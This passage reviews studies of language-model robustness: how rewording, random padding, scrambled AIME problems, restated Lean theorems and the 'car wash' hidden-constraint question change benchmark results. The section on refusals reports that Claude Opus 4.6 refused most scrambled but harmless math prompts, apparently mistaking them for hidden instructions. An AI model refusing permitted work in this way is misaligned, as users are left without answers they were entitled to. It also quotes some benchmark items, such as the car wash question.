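A drop in the average doesn't show how often wording decides whether a particular answer is right. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the changes made to them. An invented example illustrates the method with four questions in four versions each, where 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one.

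| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Success rate q | q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total variance comes from all 16 answers taken together. Half of them are correct, so the overall success rate s is 0.5 and the variance is s(1 − s) = 0.25.

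The variance within each question is q(1 − q). It is zero for A and D, where the version makes no difference, and 0.1875 for B and C. The average over the four questions, 0.094, is the part of the variance due to wording.

What remains is the variance between the questions, meaning how far the four success rates lie from their average of 0.5. The squared distances are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.25, with an average of 0.156. This part reflects how hard each question is for the model. The two parts add up exactly:

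s(1 − s) = variance of the q's + average of q(1 − q)

0.25 = 0.156 + 0.094

Wording therefore accounts for 0.094 / 0.25, or 37.5%, of the variance. With the same 50% score, the wording share would be zero if the model had answered A and B correctly in every version and C and D in none, and 100% if it had answered every question correctly in exactly two versions.

The actual share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than about a quarter for the commercial ones. It was above half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the other four benchmarks, difficulty mattered more.

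"Half the variance" is easy to misread as half the score. A model can have a wording share of 100% and still get 95% of its answers right if its mistakes are spread evenly over all the questions, because then no question is harder for it than any other. The share also depends on which changes the researchers include. Typos in half the words and padding that disrupts the answer format both add to it, so it measures more than paraphrasing.

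Chance also adds to it. The full formula has a third part for variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, but the researchers ran each version only once, so they couldn't measure it. They assume this variation is small because their settings make the output almost repeatable, and they call their figures an upper limit. The overestimate can be large. If Model A from the first section, whose mistakes are random, answered each version only once, nearly all its variance would seem to come from wording.

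### Flips that cancel out

A model can also keep the same score while many of its answers change. This could happen if it answered 100 questions twice, once as written and once with irrelevant text before each one.

| | Right with the text | Wrong with the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the text | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong without the text | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The score is 80% both before and after the rewording, because five correct answers became wrong and five wrong ones became right. Anyone who saw only the two scores would conclude that the rewording had no effect.

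Hua and colleagues checked their automatic judge by having people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 sets of instructions. The result was the same every time for 73% of the questions, which the researchers present as evidence of stability. But the other 27% switched between right and wrong at least once, and on GPQA 48% of the questions did.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, studied such flips directly. They placed about 10,000 tokens of random three- to eight-letter strings before each question. Critics had argued that the remarks Apple's researchers added to arithmetic problems might be relevant, an objection that doesn't apply to random strings. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks.

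Because a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next by chance, each model answered every question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, using each of ten nonsense texts twice. For each question, the researchers subtracted the success rate without the nonsense from the success rate with it. The average of these differences is the change in the score. To measure instability, they dropped the minus signs before averaging, so that gains and losses don't cancel. If the success rate falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 30% to 70% on another, the score on the two doesn't change, but the instability is 40 points. They also report the average drop on the tenth of the questions where the success rate fell most.

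Both measures would be above zero even if the nonsense had no effect, because accuracy varies by chance from one batch of runs to the next. For a question that a model gets right half the time, two batches of 20 runs differ by about 12 percentage points on average. The researchers estimated this chance difference by repeatedly drawing two batches from the runs without nonsense, and subtracted it. The table gives the corrected results, in percentage points, for five models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

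| Model | Score without nonsense | Change in score | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Grok's average score barely changed, but its success rate on the worst-hit tenth of the questions fell by 21 points. Other averages changed more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 on a benchmark of short factual questions.

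Zhang and colleagues found no link between how ambiguous a question was and how much the results on it changed. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes in different models was 0.00 on average, so a question that nonsense makes harder for one model is no more likely than others to become harder for another. Results changed somewhat more on questions where a model was already unsure (a correlation of 0.21), but they could improve or worsen.

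Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to produce some instability. Real web pages and earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark, which are closer to the text in a long conversation, also produced some. Additional training can make the problem worse. The chat versions of two open models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, scored higher than the base versions but were less stable.

The models in the table answered without reasoning first. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its steps, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. Romanou and colleagues found a much smaller benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average loss to typos and similar changes fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5.4 became far more stable with a little reasoning, but more reasoning didn't always help. At its high setting, it made almost none of the calculation errors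 that had caused most of its losses on MMLU-Pro, but on some questions it still solved a different problem from the one it was given.

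## Competition mathematics and theorems restated

The reworded benchmarks mostly tested knowledge, reading and short calculations. Competition problems take longer chains of reasoning, and the best models now solve nearly every problem in some contests. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested whether that success depends on how a problem is presented. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, they altered the text of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for US school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

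### Scrambled competition problems

A program changed the problem text in 13 ways without altering the numbers, the logic or the answer. The mildest changes put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives, or swapped words for their opposites and added a list explaining each swap. Others reversed the order of words or sentences, mixed the problem with a second one, or arranged its letters in a pattern.

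The phrase "Let p be prime" is enough to show two of them. Spelling each word backwards gives "teL p eb emirp". The "vertical snake" writes the phrase down the first column of a grid, up the second, down the third and up the fourth. With dots for spaces and empty cells, it looks like this:

```
Le..
ebp.
t.re
.pim
```

Each prompt explains the rule in plain English and tells the model to restore the original text before solving the problem. The researchers wrote programs that undo every change, which confirms that no information is lost. They required each change to be simple enough that a person could decode the text with pen and paper and then solve the problem as well as before, but they do not report testing this on people.

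The leading models from OpenAI and Google lost relatively little accuracy, an average of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accuracy fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 55% for Nemotron-7B. AIME 2024 had been public for about two years, so a model that decoded part of a problem might have recognised it and recalled the rest. The leading models might therefore do worse on new problems scrambled in the same way.

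The size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of change. Gemini scored 98% when the snake ran along the rows of the grid and 65% when it ran along the columns, while Qwen3 fell from 16% to about 1%. The mildest of the 13 changes, which are the closest to ordinary rewording, did relatively little harm to any of the models. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) points out that ciphers and reversals are not natural variation, and finds that stronger models cope well with reworded school problems.

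### Refusals and failures to decode

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 41.7% on average, far more than the other two leading models. Golikov and colleagues examined its answers and found that refusals, rather than bad reasoning, caused the drop. Claude refused most of the prompts that required rearranging symbols. The researchers suspect that safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, but they didn't test this.

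Claude's 41.7% shouldn't count as a loss of mathematical ability, because we can't tell from a refusal whether the model can solve the problem. Someone who needs an answer is still no better off with a refusal than with a wrong answer.

Failures on problems that must first be decoded are harder to classify. A common word such as "prime" is often a single token, but its reversal, "emirp", usually breaks into several unfamiliar pieces, and the model has to know how those pieces are spelled to restore the word. Qwen3 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions scored 0% on some changes that break words into separate letters. Because the benchmark marks only the final answer, these scores don't show whether the models failed to restore the problem or restored it and then failed to solve it.

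Some models may also have run out of tokens. On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 of the 32,000 tokens allowed and got none right. Scoring the restored text separately would show how many of these failures involve mathematics. Still, unscrambling letters by a stated rule is elementary, and it is odd that a model can solve AIME problems but not do this, even though those problems require no unscrambling.

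Golikov and colleagues tried to separate reasoning from decoding by putting several unaltered problems into one prompt and grading only the answer to the last one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little or no accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and all the open-weight models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse than when the prompt contained a single problem. Decoding can't explain the drop, since the problems were unaltered, and neither can the length limit, since the researchers counted answers that hit it as correct.

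They conclude that earlier reasoning permanently interferes with later reasoning because the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it, can't disregard old steps. The experiment didn't change this mechanism, so it doesn't establish their conclusion. A model given four problems might instead do less work on each.

### Theorems in other words

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, used restatements that need no decoding. They had GPT-4o restate each of 50 theorems from Lean's library Mathlib in up to eight ways. A restatement might change the notation, reverse a comparison, or replace "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors". Nine models then had to say whether each of the 366 statements, including the originals, was true or false. The intended answer was always "true".

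The theorems are much easier than competition problems. One is that every natural number divides zero. GPT-4o accepted it in that form, but answered "false" when asked whether zero has every natural number as a divisor.

The main measure is the semantic consistency rate, or SCR:

SCR = theorems judged correctly in every version / all theorems

This rate resembles pass^k, but uses different wordings instead of repeated runs. A theorem that a model gets wrong in every version also lowers the rate, so a low rate doesn't always mean that the model changed its answer. The table shows six of the nine models.

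| Model | Accuracy on all questions (%) | SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 96.4 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 50 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 86% of the 366 questions correctly but got every version right for only 25 of the 50 theorems, an SCR of 50%. Its wrong answers, about 51 in all, were spread over the other 25 theorems, about two on each. With the same number of wrong answers, its SCR would have been about 85% if they had all fallen on seven or eight theorems, and zero if they had been spread over all 50.

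Much of the gap between Haiku and DeepSeek V3 comes from their difference in accuracy. A model with an independent 86% chance of answering each question correctly would get all seven versions right for 35% of theorems. At 96.4%, it would do so for 77%. Thomas and Thomas also warn about this effect of accuracy. When they shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among all the questions, the highest and lowest SCRs were 40 points apart, compared with 32 in the actual results. The actual SCRs were about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones on average, because a model's mistakes tend to fall on the same theorems.

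For a fairer comparison, the researchers counted how often a model failed at least one restatement of a theorem it got right in the original wording. All nine models got 43 theorems right in the original wording. Haiku failed at least one restatement for 18 of these theorems, and DeepSeek V3 did so for two.

Every model faces the same theorems, but small error rates still add up across restatements. A model that misses 8% of restatements at random will miss at least one of six about 39% of the time, which is close to Haiku's result. But Haiku's errors were consistent rather than random. When the researchers asked each question eight times at a temperature of 0.7, Haiku failed at least one restatement in six or more of the eight runs for 35% of the theorems it had got right in the original wording. The figure was 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% for DeepSeek V3.

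DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, was among the steadiest, so these results don't repeat the divide between leading and open-weight models in the scrambled AIME problems. But the study didn't include the strongest reasoning models of 2026. Models without reasoning also had only 20 tokens for their reply, so the study tested quick judgements more than mathematical argument. On 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, the answers of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, varied least with the wording.

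### Restatements that changed the theorem

Some of GPT-4o's restatements were wrong. Two people checked 15 of those that replaced connecting words such as "if", and seven no longer matched the theorem. One theorem states that if a number divides each of two numbers, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o wrote that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. The benchmark marked models wrong when they correctly answered "false".

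Excluding the seven faulty restatements lowered the average failure rate in this group from 22% to about 11%. The 47% figure applies only to a small sample of one kind of restatement. When Thomas and Thomas removed 11 doubtful questions from the whole benchmark, the main results hardly changed.

In their best-known example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that √x ≥ 0 for every real number x, but answered "false" when asked about the equivalent inequality 0 ≤ √x. The equals sign is essential because √x > 0 is false when x = 0.

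Negative numbers are also a problem. In Lean, the square root of a negative number is zero by convention, which makes the theorem true for every real x. In school mathematics, a negative number has no real square root, so someone who hasn't been told about Lean's convention could reasonably reject both versions, but not just one.

Thomas and Thomas report that Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the restatements that reverse a comparison, while GPT-4o failed none, and they treat this as a weakness particular to Claude. The evidence is thin, because 16.7% fits two failures among 12 questions. When the researchers extended the benchmark to 103 theorems, Claude's failure rate was 8.3%, which fits two failures among 24.

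### Paraphrased problems and machine-checked proof

Ordinary paraphrases of competition problems test rewording more directly than ciphers do. For *MAGENTA* (September 2026), Leang, Li and colleagues had one language model paraphrase all 30 AIME 2026 problems and another check that each paraphrase kept the quantities, the conditions and the answer. They then tested two sizes of the model K2-Horizon, alone and as part of a system that ties each answer to a proof in Lean.

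| Model | Original problems | Paraphrased problems |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
| K2-Horizon-7B | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Either model with proof checking | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

The drops of 3.3 and 10 points are one problem and three problems. Leang and colleagues interpret them as confirmation that models are sensitive to rewording, but chance could easily produce them. Suppose the smaller model's result changed on only three problems, each time from right to wrong. If wording had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. If the result changed on more problems, with some gains among the losses, the evidence would be even weaker.

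In the proof-checking system, K2-Horizon first solves the problem in ordinary language. A second model translates the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, and a third judges whether the translation is faithful. A fourth model writes a proof, which Lean checks. If the proof fails, the third model judges whether the error is in the mathematics or the code, and the system tries again.

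K2-Horizon-7B needed an average of five rounds of mathematical correction per problem on the original AIME 2026. It reached its perfect score through repeated attempts with feedback, whereas the lower scores are for the model working alone. The comparison shows that checking can recover answers the model misses on its own, but it doesn't show that proof checking makes a model less sensitive to wording. Two scores of 100% would also not show whether the paraphrases required extra attempts.

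Lean can only check the statement it receives, and the translation into Lean is a restatement that can be wrong. In a separate experiment on the original problems, Leang and colleagues removed the step that judges translations. Lean then accepted the system's proofs for 11 problems, but the system's answers to five of them were wrong. With that step included, Lean accepted 19 proofs and none of the answers were wrong.

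The study provides little evidence about how the leading models handle paraphrased problems. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved all 30 original problems, but the researchers didn't test them on the paraphrases. They also note that changing the numbers would be a stronger test for contamination, because a model that had memorised an answer could still recognise a paraphrased problem.

### Predicting which correct answers will break

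If some correct answers are fragile, it would help to identify them without testing many rewrites of each problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to do this from a model's internal activity, using olympiad problems. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break* (November 2026), Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues report on their entry.

The organisers label a combination of model and problem only if the model always solves the original. They then measure its accuracy on up to seven kinds of rewrite, including paraphrases, new names, typos and distracting text. If a₀ is the accuracy on the original and a₁ to a₇ are the accuracies on the rewrites, the label depends on the largest drop:

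Δ = max(a₀ − aᵢ)

The answer is labeled "robust" if Δ is at most 0.10 and "spurious" if Δ is at least 0.25. Values in between get no label. One kind of rewrite can therefore be enough to get an answer labeled spurious, even if the other six have no effect.

Ishraq and colleagues predicted these labels from difficulty. As a measure of difficulty, they recorded how many tokens the small model Qwen3.5-4B wrote on each of 497 other olympiad problems, and they fitted formulas that estimate this number from a model's internal activity as it reads a problem. Lugoloobi and Russell had already shown that such activity contains information about difficulty. Ishraq and colleagues predicted that the answer was robust if the estimate was below a threshold. They compared this method with two simpler ones, one that makes the same prediction for every problem a given model solves and one that uses only the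 problem's length.

| Method | Four small open models (34 cases) | gpt-oss-120b (37 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every problem | 18 correct | 25 correct |
| Length of the problem | 24 correct | 27 correct |
| Estimated difficulty | 28 correct | 26 correct |

Estimated difficulty worked best for the small models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. It gave no clear benefit for the larger gpt-oss-120b, where the estimate came from Qwen's activity rather than the model's own. The researchers also tried to measure how familiar a problem was by the probability the model assigned to its text, but this did worse than guessing on the small models' cases.

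The researchers had already examined the same 34 cases when they decided that easier problems should count as robust, so the 28 correct predictions aren't an independent test. On 14 cases that the organisers kept hidden, predictions based on estimated difficulty were right ten times, and the constant prediction was right nine times.

The relationship also reversed on MATH, a collection of easier competition problems, where one model's answers to easy problems were more often spurious than its answers to hard ones. This is probably because the problems were tested unevenly. Most of the spurious labels came from rewrites that moved the problem to a new subject area, and 88% of the easiest problems had such a rewrite, compared with 45% of the hardest. Among the 39 problems without one, easier problems were again more robust, but the researchers chose this subset after seeing the reversal.

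A larger difficulty is that the "spurious" label may cover sound solutions. One of the seven kinds of rewrite adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that no solution exists. In the organisers' olympiad sample, this rewrite was decisive in 43% of cases, while surface changes such as typos and new names rarely mattered. These figures come from only seven problems, but if they hold more widely, many "spurious" answers come from sound solutions by models that don't check whether a problem is consistent.

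When the organisers labelled more than one model on a problem, they always gave those models the same label. This may be because the models all missed the same subtle contradiction. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that irrelevant text affected different questions in different models.

Ishraq and colleagues tested this weakness with 164 contradictory versions of problems from other US school competitions. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B pointed out the contradiction in none of its 274 answers and gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. In another experiment, Qwen3.5-4B detected 23% of the contradictions added to the fifth of problems most familiar to it, and 39% of those added to the least familiar fifth. Differences in problem length explain part of that gap. The rest would fit Malek and colleagues' finding that models given altered puzzles often repeated the solution to the well-known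 version.

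## The car wash question

The contradictions added to competition problems were easy to miss because the rest of each problem looked normal. In February 2026, a much simpler question with a similar catch spread online. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They have to drive because the car needs to be there.

A Mastodon user named Kévin posted the question on 15 February, and four AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity) all recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the question then drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. Jo links the question to the frame problem, described by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969, in which a system must work out which of many unstated facts matter to a decision. The question leaves out where the car is.

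Wunderlich ran the first large test for Opper, a company whose service connects to many models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. When 53 models were asked once each, 11 chose "drive". In a second round, each model was asked ten times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is an older, small model, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times.

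The polling service Rapidata asked 10,000 people to choose between the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven models did better and 46 did worse, although Wunderlich's post says 48 did worse. Ten runs per model are too few for a close comparison. A model with a 71.5% chance of being right would get at least eight of ten right about 42% of the time, so the two models that scored eight may be no better than the average person.

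### Two reasons to answer "drive"

Perplexity's model Sonar chose driving when Wunderlich asked it once. It argued that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but chose walking every time. The first answer counted as correct, although the argument had nothing to do with where the car was.

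A model could also answer correctly because it favours driving whenever a car is mentioned. The researchers who built two tests, HOB and CORE-100, therefore compare each question (the constraint-present version) with one in which the hidden requirement no longer applies (the constraint-absent version). In the constraint-absent version of the car wash question, the person wants to buy a coffee instead of a car wash, so the car can stay at home and most people would walk the 50 metres.

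Let pA be the share of runs in which a model chooses driving when the constraint is present, and pR the share in which it chooses driving when the constraint is absent. (The letters stand for "active" and "removed".) Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is 0 even though it gets every car wash question right. A model that always answers "walk" also scores 0, as does one that answers at random. Only a model that always answers "drive" for the car wash and "walk" for the coffee shop scores 1. For questions that aren't about travel, the option that respects the constraint takes the place of "drive".

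Over the 100 pairs in CORE-100, GPT-5.4 had a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31, so its selectivity was S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. For the human raters, S = 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86, or 0.87 from the unrounded rates. GPT-5.4 was only about four or five points behind the raters on the questions where the constraint was present. Most of the gap in selectivity comes from the questions where the constraint was absent, which GPT-5.4 answered as if it were present about three times as often as the raters did.

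The same two numbers show when ordinary accuracy flatters a model. A test made up only of constraint-present questions gives a score of pA. A test with equal numbers of both versions gives the average of pA and 1 − pR, which equals (1 + S)/2. The difference between the two scores is

pA − (1 + S)/2 = (pA + pR − 1)/2

This is positive whenever pA + pR is more than 1, that is, when the model picks the constraint-respecting option more than half the time across both versions. GPT-5.4's score falls from 0.92 to 0.81 when both versions count. All ten models that took CORE-100 had a sum above 1, so the one-sided score overstated the performance of each by 4 to 11 points.

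Selectivity weights two mistakes equally, although one has worse consequences. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives 50 metres for a coffee still gets the coffee. The correct answer to a constraint-absent question is often only what most people would prefer. A high pR is good evidence that a model isn't responding to the constraint, but it doesn't mean the model's advice would fail.

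### Distance against the hidden constraint

If a model has understood that the car must be at the car wash, the distance shouldn't matter. The researchers tested this on seven open models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the car wash with a coffee shop at the same distances. The models wrote no text. A program read off the probability of each answer word and calculated

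s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means both answers are equally likely. For Qwen3.5-27B, the score for a car wash 10 metres away was +2.4, which makes "walk" about 11 times as likely as "drive". For the coffee shop it was +6.1, which makes "walk" about 450 times as likely.

| Model | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash: first prefers driving at | Coffee shop: first prefers driving at |
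|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

Every model leaned more toward driving for the car wash than for the coffee, so the hidden constraint had some effect. But the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. At 100 metres, six of the seven models still favoured walking to the car wash.

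GPT-OSS-120B got the question right even though the constraint moved its score by only 3.0 at 10 metres, compared with 13.9 for Qwen3-4B. Its score had barely favoured walking to the coffee shop, so a small change was enough to switch its answer to driving. Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, but the example shows how a general tendency to favour driving can produce the correct answer.

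The researchers also blanked out or replaced parts of the question. Changing the distance nearly always affected the score more than changing the purpose of the trip. However, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.5 to 38 depending on the model and the replacement, so the researchers draw only a rough conclusion from it.

These results describe a model's immediate preference, before it writes any reasoning, and that preference can change with the format. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six phrasings here, but in Wunderlich's test, where it had to give reasons, it chose driving in only one of ten runs.

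Some unstated requirements had a much stronger effect. When six of the models had to decide how to get a large purchase home, four always chose an option that could carry it, regardless of distance. When a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the person needed, five of the six rejected it at every price difference. Results from the car wash question therefore don't generalize to all unstated requirements.

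### Five kinds of hidden constraint

HOB covers a wider range of situations, with 500 questions put to 14 models ten times each. It includes 142 basic questions with a hidden constraint, 141 rewrites without it, and variants that make the misleading detail stronger or the constraint more obvious. A language model judged the answers. The table shows average accuracy on the basic questions.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy (%) |
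|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7 |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9 |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3 |

Presence was clearly the hardest kind. Accuracy on it ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%.

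Models were also more accurate when the misleading detail was weaker. In 19 scenarios the researchers wrote the detail in three strengths, for example by placing the car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest version to 76.1% and then 84.3% with the weakest. The models may not have noticed the constraint more often, though, because people often drive two miles even when they don't need the car at the other end.

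Average accuracy on the rewrites without a constraint was only 73.9%, but these rewrites are a weak control because they change more than the constraint. In one, the person who wanted a clean car before a road trip instead wants to pick up a gift card for a friend's birthday from the car wash counter. The two versions of a question also differed in length by an average of ten words.

Testing a model only on questions with a constraint usually overstates its ability, but HOB contains an exception. GPT-OSS-120B was right on 70.6% of the questions with a constraint and 87.2% of those without, so it leaned away from the constraint-respecting option, and such a test would understate its ability. On CORE-100 the same model leaned toward that option, so a lean measured on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

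### One hundred minimal pairs

CORE-100 fixes the main fault in HOB. Each of its 100 scenarios is a minimal pair, and the edit that changes which option people prefer is typically two or three words long. The two versions can differ in length by at most two words. Five people rated each version, and at least four had to prefer the same option. Nobody rated both versions of a scenario in the same round, and two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed.

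The researchers needed 141 candidates to get 100 usable scenarios. They dropped some because the constraint was debatable. Many jewellers do replace watch batteries, for example, and household bleach can chlorinate a pool.

In July 2026 they put the questions to ten models, seven times each. The table gives results for seven of the models and the human raters. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios in which something has to be present, like the car at the car wash.

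| | pA | pR | S | pA, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

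Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the constraint-respecting option in both versions, even though the constraint applied in only one. This error is called over-application. Claude ranks first of the ten models by ordinary accuracy but fourth by selectivity, and GPT-5.4 falls from seventh to ninth.

GPT-5.4 handled the four other kinds of constraint almost perfectly, so nearly all its missed constraints were of the car wash type. In one scenario, where a person wants new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Over-application was more evenly spread, with an average pR between 0.19 and 0.28 for every kind of constraint.

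The human figures are somewhat inflated. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least 80% of the raters agreed and used the same ratings to measure human performance. The raters' selectivity therefore couldn't have been below 0.6 on any pair. The majority's view also defines the correct answer, so a model that always sides with the majority can beat the individual raters. DeepSeek V4 Pro's narrow lead over the raters therefore means little.

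Grading errors can also make models appear to over-apply a constraint when they haven't. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 as a grader and told it about the constraint in the original question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to questions without the constraint as wrong. When the instructions left the constraint out, it graded all of these answers correctly. The scores in the table avoid this problem because they come from a program that reads which option the model chose.

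### Requests that can't work

One of the two options in the car wash question is right, but some requests have no workable answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests of this kind in a benchmark called SaliTrap. In one, a person wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, and in another, a person plans to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not go on to produce a plan.

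Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, and scores fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose. The researchers rewrote requests until a strong reasoning model failed them, and kept the versions it failed. They say the benchmark can't show how common such failures are in everyday use.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but passed only 14.4% of these requests, while GPT-5.4 passed 41.2%. Choosing the workable one of two options and objecting to a user's whole plan are evidently different skills, or at least different habits.

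Many failing answers mentioned the problem. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 recognised that the request couldn't work but complied anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time even after recognising a trap, but that figure excludes the cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. With those included, it complied in about 56% of the cases where it recognised the trap.

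The researchers then took the requests that four models had recognised as impossible but answered anyway, and asked about the underlying fact on its own. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This supports the researchers' view that the models had the knowledge but didn't use it. The support is limited to these cases, which they selected because the model had already shown some awareness of the problem.

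### Prompts that seem to fix the failure

If a model has the relevant knowledge, better instructions might help it use that knowledge. Jo tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, running each set of instructions 20 times. One set told the model to work through four steps from a job interview method: the situation, the task, the action and the result.

| Instructions given with the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
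|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Adviser, plus the four steps | 17 |
| Adviser, four steps and facts | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

The four steps made a large difference. Jo attributes another 10 points to the facts and 5 to the background, but those gains are just two answers and one answer, and chance could easily produce them.

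Jo also noticed that, in the second step, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car has to move, "drive" is a natural continuation.

The improvement didn't carry over to a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with the short prompt. Jo then tested the prompt of an interview-coaching service, which contained the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

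Jo attributes the failures to the long prompt, which told the model to lead with specifics, so it gave its conclusion before it had reasoned. In one manual test, its answer began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. But this example isn't typical of the failures. Jo's scoring program found no mention of the constraint in the 20 wrong answers with the first profile. With the second profile, it found a mention in only two of the six correct answers, so some of the correct answers may have had little to do with where the car was.

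The long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and limited the length of its answers, so the number of instructions may not have been what hurt its performance. Jo never ran Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so we can't tell from its perfect score how much they helped.

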